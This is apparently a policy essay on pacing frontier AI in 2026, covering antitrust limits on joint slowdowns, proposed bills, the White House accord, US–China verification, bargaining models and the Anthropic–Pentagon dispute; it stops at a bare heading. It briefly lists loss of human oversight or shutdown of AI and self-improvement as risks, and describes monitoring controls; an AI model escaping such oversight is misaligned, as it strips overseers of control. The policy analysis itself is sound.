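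OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, and Anthropic slowed some of its training in the summer after incidents of its own. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that one lab slowed down because another had. But the cases are few and involve only two companies, and a lab that quietly postponed a training run after hearing about a rival's pause would have left no public trace.

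The dates when each lab's internal models first reached a given capability would be much better evidence. A researcher could use them to check whether the time between one lab's models grew after another lab paused. The labs have these dates, and evaluators working inside the labs could ask to publish them after a delay.

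## Who may set the pace: companies, agreements between them, or the state

None of the 2026 delays visibly slowed a rival, so slowing the whole field would probably take an agreement among the labs or a law. Either would affect people who had no part in the decision, including smaller developers, customers and anyone an accident might harm. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry should not police itself.

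| Who sets the pace | Who has to consent | Who enforces it | Whom voters can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | Its own leadership | The lab itself | Nobody |
| Several labs, by agreement | The labs that sign | The other signatories, mainly by threatening to speed up again | Only the officials who allowed the agreement |
| The state, by law | Congress, and normally the president | Regulators and courts | Members of Congress and the president |

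A lab acting alone can slow down or speed up again without anyone's permission. Its employees and customers can leave, but they cannot vote out the chief executive. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its pacing proposals whenever they hinder the company.

Only a law gives people outside the industry a say in who decides, and there is some public support for one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But people who favor a slowdown in a poll might not accept a particular rule and its drawbacks. A slowdown ordered in Washington would also affect people everywhere, though only Americans elect Congress.

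Legislation is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's first step toward pacing is to give outside evaluators permanent access to each lab, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had received such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information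 and ask them to delay publication.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people around them, many will eventually apply to work for the lab, and if the lab's own funders match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on those funders. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

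The criticism is fair about enforcement, since a voluntary evaluator can't stop a training run. But a prompt, credible report could still reassure rivals. OpenAI's right to request delays is therefore a weakness, because a report that arrives months late is of little use to them.

Labs could fund evaluators the way national banks in the United States fund their examiners, by paying fees to a federal regulator that employs the examiners. Labs would then pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators or setting their salaries.

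### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm to competition. If three labs promised one another to release nothing for six months, a plaintiff could call that a limit on output. A company can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

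Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that defended an agreement by blaming competition for unsafe AI would be making a very similar argument.

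In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI labs could argue that they would be delaying something dangerous, whereas the carmakers delayed something that protected the public. A court might accept that distinction, but few executives would want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

Without an antitrust exemption, each lab can legally slow down on its own, and labs can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Joint safety research is easier to defend than a joint delay. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage labs from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources.

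Public statements can also carry legal risk. On September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Supporting a policy isn't the same as agreeing to carry it out, but in 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, with using a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war. A chief executive should therefore probably get legal advice before publicly offering to slow down if competitors do the same.

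Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The Trump administration has refused to waive antitrust law for a joint slowdown. A waiver would have protected companies only from suits by the federal government, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

Lawfare describes a more modest option for joint safety research. The Justice Department and the FTC could restore and update their guidance on cooperation between competitors, making clear that they would judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason. The labs would want Congress to give them firmer protection for a joint slowdown.

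### The Banks and Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI.

Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval. The risks the bill lists include theft or distillation of models by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Self-improvement by AI also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others.

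The agreement's "exclusive purpose" must be to reduce such a risk, and at most an insubstantial part of it may serve any other aim. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they met this standard and acted in good faith. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

The purpose test could cause trouble for honest companies. Suppose three labs postpone a training run because they fear losing control of the resulting model, and one of them also saves $500 million on computing. A customer's lawyers could argue that the saving was a substantial part of the delay's purpose, and the lab would have to prove otherwise. Since almost any delay saves somebody money, cautious lawyers might advise against relying on the exemption.

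The sentence in the bill that rules out price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization mentions only information sharing, not joint delays. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a summary by one of the sponsors, lists all four as still illegal. A court would probably refuse to treat a price agreement as a delay anyway, but Congress could easily extend the sentence to cover joint delays.

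Secrecy is a more serious flaw. The bill would require officials to withhold the companies' notices from the public. That makes sense for details an attacker could use, but it also means the labs could agree to hold back AI for a year without the public ever learning about it. The bill also doesn't assign anyone to check that the companies keep their promises.

Many of the bill's supporters care more about theft than about speed. The complaint in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* is that American labs are not working together to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. The House version had nine cosponsors from both parties in July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce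 it.

### The incumbency objection

Critics suspect that the leading labs want a slowdown because they are in the lead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports other critics' warnings that a slowdown could strengthen the frontier labs just as many companies are trying to catch up. A speaker quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the labs to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

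Karpf, who believes Amodei is sincere, makes a similar argument about regulation. Karpf notes that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. In August, the White House met the major AI companies to go over its framework for evaluating models, then kept the framework private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

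The usual reply is that a race endangers everyone, including small companies and people who never use AI. Gan's model supports this, though its inputs are invented. A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, so we can't judge from its motives whether racing is safe, but they are a good reason not to let it write the rule. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling for regulation but not for leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

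Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends largely on whom it binds. Suppose a challenger is six months behind and a rule halves every developer's speed. The challenger stays just as far behind, and covering that distance now takes a year instead of six months. If the rule halves speed only at the frontier, the challenger continues at full speed and catches up with the leaders after a year, so that rule would be very hard to describe as protection for incumbents.

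However, the rule would let more labs reach the frontier, so more of them would be racing if it later collapsed. The leaders may also be reluctant to accept a rule that helps their competitors catch up, so critics could learn something by asking Anthropic and OpenAI which version they prefer.

A cartel harms its customers mainly by raising prices. If a rule limits only the speed of development, the labs can still compete to sell the models they already have, and customers should get much of the benefit. The labs would still make some extra profit, because existing models would take longer to become obsolete. They shouldn't share information about prices or costs, or agree on who serves which customers.

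A rule along these lines could answer most of both sides' concerns. Congress or a regulator would write it, publish its terms and make it expire unless renewed. It would apply to any developer that reached the frontier, including new ones, and would not cover older models. Measuring the frontier would be the hard part. A revenue threshold is easier to apply, but it could miss a well-funded newcomer with a very capable model and hardly any sales.

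### What Washington has done so far

An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary review of AI models before their release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

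The government nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes improvised responses like this, in which surprised officials use powers not designed for frontier AI and the company gets no due process. It wants Congress to pass a law instead. A law with clear powers and a right of appeal would constrain the government as well as the labs.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown. They turned to the government even though their own employers could have delayed a model without any new law.

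On September 29, executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should keep it from hacking into systems.
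2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

A company could follow all four of the accord's terms and still double its speed. The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility".

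The accord originally had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed to some in early December. Each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aims to hold its first board review. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

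The companies agreed to these dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that started work in October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the head of the FTC is a vice chair. The labs discuss common safety standards with an official whose agency could sue them for anticompetitive agreements. The official's involvement may reassure the labs' lawyers, but it doesn't exempt the labs from antitrust law.

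The government's independence is also open to question. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

### Proposals for a law

Amodei's essay of November 30 goes beyond the accord. It proposes five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
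- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Risk assessments, audits and evaluators mostly produce information, while Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would directly limit the pace. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, whereas in June his proposals centered on mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A power over training would let the government act before a dangerous model existed.

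OpenAI has supported mandatory testing but with a weaker role for the state. Its June blueprint would require the federal testing center, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have little effect. OpenAI's November 30 statement went further by also proposing limits on capability.

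Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits that same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The labs can agree that they need limits and still disagree about who should set them and how strict they should be.

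Congress has been negotiating over a less ambitious bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted in the House. The bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report on safety before deploying new frontier models. It would also override some state laws, which Republican Chip Roy called a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The safety reports might delay a release slightly, but they wouldn't stop a lab from using an unreleased model for research.

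| Measure | Binding? | Does it limit speed? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on review | No | A 30-day review before release, if the lab takes part | Signed in June |
| Banks and Schiff bill | No lab has to take part | Lets labs agree on limits | A bill, introduced in July |
| White House accord | No | No | Signed, with deadlines in December and January |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, for large developers | Not directly | A proposal in the House |
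| Amodei's five principles | Yes, if Congress adopts them | Yes | An outline, published on November 30 |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes. That may improve the chances of a stricter law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. So a bill limiting the pace of releases would probably need either the president's support or many Republican votes.

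### Agreement with China

An American law would slow only the labs it covers, so Amodei's third step is to seek coordination with China while keeping chip export controls.

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

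The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has announced any agreement on the speed of development. An incident channel could help them avoid misunderstanding an accident, but neither side would learn from it how quickly the other was developing AI.

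Trump could promise China that American labs would slow down, but under the accord he has no power to make them. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for an American law before accepting such a promise.

Both sides would then need a way to detect cheating. Suppose they agree to work at half speed and a Chinese lab secretly continues at full speed. The lab would gain half a month of normal progress every month and erase a seven-month American lead in 14 months. Inspections every three months would limit the secret gain to about six weeks. If the agreement required a complete stop, the same cheating would gain three months between inspections.

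The difficulty of inspection depends on the rule. A very large training run needs many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could start with a register of chips and data centers, then compare the declared work with power use and computer logs. They would also have to look for undeclared chips. A 90-day wait before internal use would be much harder to check, because the model would already exist and using it for AI research would look the same from outside as serving customers. Inspectors would need to see which model handled which task, probably with staff inside the lab.

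Each government would worry that the other's inspectors might steal models or research methods. They might more readily accept inspectors from a third country, or equipment that reported only whether a lab had broken a specific limit. Both sides would need to be able to check the equipment for hidden flaws. Without any inspection, they would have to rely on espionage, and perhaps on threats to sabotage each other's data centers.

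## How concentrated AI capability changes bargaining power

Governments, labs and citizens bargain over how fast AI should develop, who gets the best models, what those models cost and how armies may use them. How much each side can demand depends largely on its outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash worked out how two equally skilled and patient negotiators would divide the value of a deal. Suppose a deal is worth V to a state and a lab together. Without it, the lab would get A and the state would get B. If the lab's share of the deal is x, the state gets V − x. Nash's solution is the value of x that maximizes

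(x − A)(V − x − B),

which is the lab's gain over its outside option multiplied by the state's. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so each side gets its outside option plus half of what remains. For the lab, that is

x = A + (V − A − B) / 2.

The table applies this to a deal worth 100, with a lab that would get nothing without it.

| What a rival supplier would give the state | Loss the state can impose if the lab refuses | Lab's share | State's share |
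|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| 80 | 30 | −5 | 105 |

If a rival offers the state 80, 20 is left to divide and the lab gets 10. If the rival offers 20, the lab gets 40. If the state can also impose a loss of 30 on the lab, the lab's outside option drops to −30 and its share falls from 40 to 25. If the state can make that threat and the rival offers 80, the lab would accept a loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 30.

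Punishing a lab usually hurts the state too. If carrying out the threat in the third row left the state 10 worse off, the lab would get 30 instead of 25. If it left the state 30 worse off, the lab would get 40, the same as with no threat.

A longer lead gives a lab more bargaining power. Suppose a state's 24-month contract with the lab produces value evenly over time, for a total of 100, and the two sides split the gain from dealing with each other equally. A rival can offer nothing useful until it catches up, and then sells an equally good model at cost. If the lab leads by six months, the state could get 75 by waiting for the rival, so the lab gets half of the remaining 25, or 12.5. If the lab leads by 18 months, the state could get only 25 by waiting, and the lab gets 37.5. A lab that pauses until its rival catches up therefore loses bargaining power as well as sales.

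Some economists think Nash's formula gives weak alternatives too much importance. With no alternatives, each side would get 50. A state that can expect 50 won't leave for a rival that offers 20, so mentioning the rival shouldn't improve its terms. If the rival offers 80, the state can insist on 80 and leave the lab with 20. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested both theories in a 1989 laboratory experiment, and the results fit this view better than Nash's. In both theories, a lab gets little when its customer has a nearly equal substitute.

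### What labs and governments can withhold

| Who | What it can withhold or impose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Its next model | A rival may soon have one as good |
| Lab | Engineers and know-how | Staff can leave for a rival or a government |
| Lab | Jobs and taxes, by moving abroad | Data centers can't move, and the state can restrict exports of chips and models |
| Government | Contracts | They may be a small part of the lab's revenue |
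| Government | Licenses, building permits and power connections | Blocking them also costs the country investment |
| Government | Compulsion | Courts can stop it, and it can't make researchers do good work |

A lab can take only minutes to cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but it has much less control over a model it has already delivered to a classified network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't alter or shut down the Claude models on the US military's systems, and can't see what users ask them. Its limits on military use exist only in its contracts. If the military ignored them, Anthropic might never find out, and could respond only by refusing to supply newer models. That refusal would hurt the military more when models improve quickly, because the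 model it already had would soon be out of date.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested many of these powers in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

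Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He considered current models too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He objected to surveillance because the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

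The department argued that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. This is a serious argument, since voters have no control over Anthropic. But a company may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous, as long as the customer is free to go elsewhere.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Amodei says no American company had received before. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

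Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They also implied different things about how easily the government could replace Claude, since a customer with plenty of good alternatives doesn't need to force anyone to sell.

Anthropic refused and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

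The contract itself gave the government little power over Anthropic. It was worth at most about $100 million a year, and by the third quarter Anthropic was earning more than that every day. But more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company about the government's measures, and Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government can evidently do more damage to a lab by frightening its other customers than by canceling a contract.

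The courts removed part of this threat. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also noted that the department could choose any supplier.

In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a designation the government had made under a different law while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. So a lab may get less help from the courts in wartime, when the government also needs its models most.

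On September 25, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

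The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from defense work, while Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in effect. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favored the government since 2018.

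#### How good the Pentagon's alternatives were

On May 1, the department announced agreements with eight other suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

The Pentagon took longer than planned to stop using Claude. It had intended to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into many of its systems. Its use ended in early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. For about seven months, the military still partly depended on a company it had declared a security risk. Anthropic could have made this period much more difficult, but it offered its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, as Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

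The Pentagon and Palantir say the replacements for Claude work well. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said users of its Maven targeting and intelligence system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have reasons to say so, since Michael led the negotiations and Palantir runs Maven. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official mainly blamed the government's software, which doesn't let staff build agents or connect AI to their email.

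Anthropic had more bargaining power when it had something rivals couldn't offer. After it announced Mythos Preview in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, while government lawyers were still defending the blacklist. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. By June, other agencies wanted it too but had no guidance from the White House, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

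This advantage didn't last. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 later that month (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). In September, the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Nash's formula treats the state as one negotiator, but here some agencies wanted the model while another wanted to exclude its maker.

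#### Why there was no deal

In Nash's model, two sides always make a deal if both would gain from it. Michael and Amodei came close to a deal but did not reach one. On March 4, after the blacklisting, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

One explanation is that the department was also negotiating with every other supplier. In January, Hegseth had ordered it to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. If it had made an exception for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have asked for one too. Lin thought the government also wanted to make an example of a critic. If so, the punishment could be worthwhile even if Anthropic didn't give in, because other companies were watching. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing their disputes with the department.

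Anthropic kept its limits and most of its business. But those limits apply only to Claude, and the Pentagon now uses other companies' models. When only one lab refuses a use, the customer can get nearly the same thing from a rival, just as it can when only one lab slows down. A dominant lab would have a better chance of preventing the uses it refuses, at least until its rivals caught up or the government forced it to allow them.

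Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model. Governments that draw the same conclusion will want several labs near the frontier, so that no single lab can dictate terms. That would strengthen the governments' bargaining position but also keep more labs competing.

### Countries without a frontier lab

Most governments have neither a frontier lab of their own nor legal authority over one, so their access to the most capable models can depend on a foreign company and its government. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations, then expanded the program in June to about 150 in more than 15 countries. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them, according to Fudan University, but most of the world's roughly 195 countries were still left out. Later in June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two newer models,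 and foreign customers had no say in the decision.

Open-weight models are the easiest alternative, though they trail the best closed models by some months. For translation, office work or most programming, a country that can run one of these models has a good outside option, so a foreign lab can't charge it much more for a slightly better model. The lag matters more for defending a power grid, because an attacker may have a newer model than the defender. The country also needs enough chips to run the model, and it depends on developers, most of them Chinese, to keep publishing new models.

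#### Market access

A country can also threaten to close its market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. Within about four weeks, OpenAI had added privacy information and an age check and restored the service. OpenAI had reason to comply, since the changes were cheap and other European regulators might have followed Italy's example.

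A more expensive demand may not work. If a country is worth $200 million a year to a lab and its rules would cost $500 million a year to follow, the lab will leave. The European Union can ask for more because it has about 450 million people, but Europeans sometimes wait longer than Americans for new models. Access to a country's market is also worth less to a lab that would rather use its scarce computing power for research than for serving more customers.

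#### Chips and equipment

A few countries without a leading lab make things that every lab needs. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips. If the Dutch government stopped exports of these machines, no lab could replace them for years.

But the labs could keep using the chips they already had, so a cutoff would do little in the first months. The Netherlands would also lose a large part of its most valuable industry. The United States could retaliate, because ASML builds the light sources for its machines in San Diego. Taiwan is even less free to threaten Washington, because it relies on the United States for weapons and possibly for military help. By Nash's formula, a threat that hurts both sides equally does not change the outcome. These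 countries would have more influence if they acted together and made a limited demand, such as a guaranteed share of computing power or early access to models for defending software.

#### Pooled projects

Countries could instead pool their resources to build a model, as European governments did for particle physics when they founded CERN in 1954, but catching up with the frontier would be very expensive. In 2025, the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centers. Anthropic alone would spend about that much in four months at its third-quarter rate of operating expenses.

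A shared model could be useful without being the best. In the example at the start of this section, a state whose alternative is worth 20 gets 60 from its deal with the lab. If a joint project to build a shared model raised the value of that alternative to 50, the state would get 75. The project would then be worth up to 15 to the state, even if the state bought the lab's model and never used the shared one. To get this gain, the state would have to convince the lab that it could switch, so the project would need a working model, trained staff and some customers.

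#### Export controls as leverage

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. China still trails the United States in computing capacity and models. The controls probably contributed to both gaps, but American companies were already ahead when the controls began.

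Governments can also bargain with such controls by offering to ease them. In the spring of 2025, China began requiring licenses for exports of several rare earth metals, and shortages forced some foreign carmakers to halt production. The United States then told American companies to stop selling chip design software to China. Neither country could quickly replace what the other was restricting, and by July, China had agreed to approve more rare earth exports and the United States had lifted its software restrictions.

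Washington can't use its chip controls both to limit China's computing power and to bargain for a slowdown. If it trades chips for a promise to slow down, China gets more computing power and could catch up faster if the agreement fails. If it never relaxes the controls, as Amodei would prefer, it needs to offer China something else.

Export controls also lose value over time, because they encourage the target to make its own substitutes. Suppose China would need five years to produce chips as good as the ones it can't buy. A new ban would leave it without such chips for five years, or only three if it had expected the ban and started work two years before.

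Companies can impose their own controls. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The decision fits American policy, but it also shows that a private company can decide which foreign firms may use one of the world's best models.

### Citizens and the value of their work

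Citizens have an outside option too, since they can stop cooperating. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) points out that democracy has been rare in history and became common only after industrialization. Automation could remove some of the conditions that helped it spread. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI with oil, which can let a government pay its bills without investing much in its people. Put together, the argument goes like this:

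1. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police.
2. People can strike, avoid taxes or refuse orders, which gives governments a reason to share wealth and power with them.
3. AI and robots may come to do most of this work, and their owners may provide most of the tax revenue.
4. A government would then lose little if its people stopped cooperating.
5. People's rights are less secure when a government loses little by ignoring them.

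Automation could therefore weaken citizens politically even if it made them richer for a time, and even if nobody used AI to seize power.

The argument depends on how much people's cooperation adds to what the government could produce alone, as Nash's formula helps to show. Suppose a government and its people can produce 100 together, the government could produce 10 without their cooperation, and the people could produce nothing without the government. The people then get 45. Now suppose automation doubles the total to 200, but the government could produce 190 of it alone. The people then get only 5. If the government could produce only 100 alone, they would get 50, slightly more than the original 45.

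#### How well the premises hold up

Governments now rely on people for tax revenue. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue, while the corporate income tax provided about 11%. If profits replaced wages, the government could tax companies more, but it would have to keep a few very large taxpayers happy instead of more than 100 million small ones.

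People have sometimes won rights when governments needed their labor or military service. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30, after millions had served in the First World War or worked in war industries. In 1980, strikes forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government banned the union two years later, but had to negotiate with it again in 1989.

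Essential work doesn't guarantee rights, however. The economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, but slaveholders used violence instead of making concessions. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they gained the vote in national elections in 1971. Valuable labor gives people leverage only if they can organize and safely refuse to work.

The premise about soldiers may matter most. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within days. Amodei warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to refuse. Both uses that Anthropic refused to allow are relevant. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey, and mass surveillance could help a government find the people organizing a strike.

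AI researchers may be among the first workers to lose this kind of leverage. Labs compete for them, and 38 employees of major AI companies filed a court brief criticizing the government's treatment of Anthropic. But by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to company figures cited by Fudan University. If AI also takes over choosing and designing experiments, a lab could lose many of its researchers without falling far behind, and their threats to resign would be less effective.

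#### Voting rights

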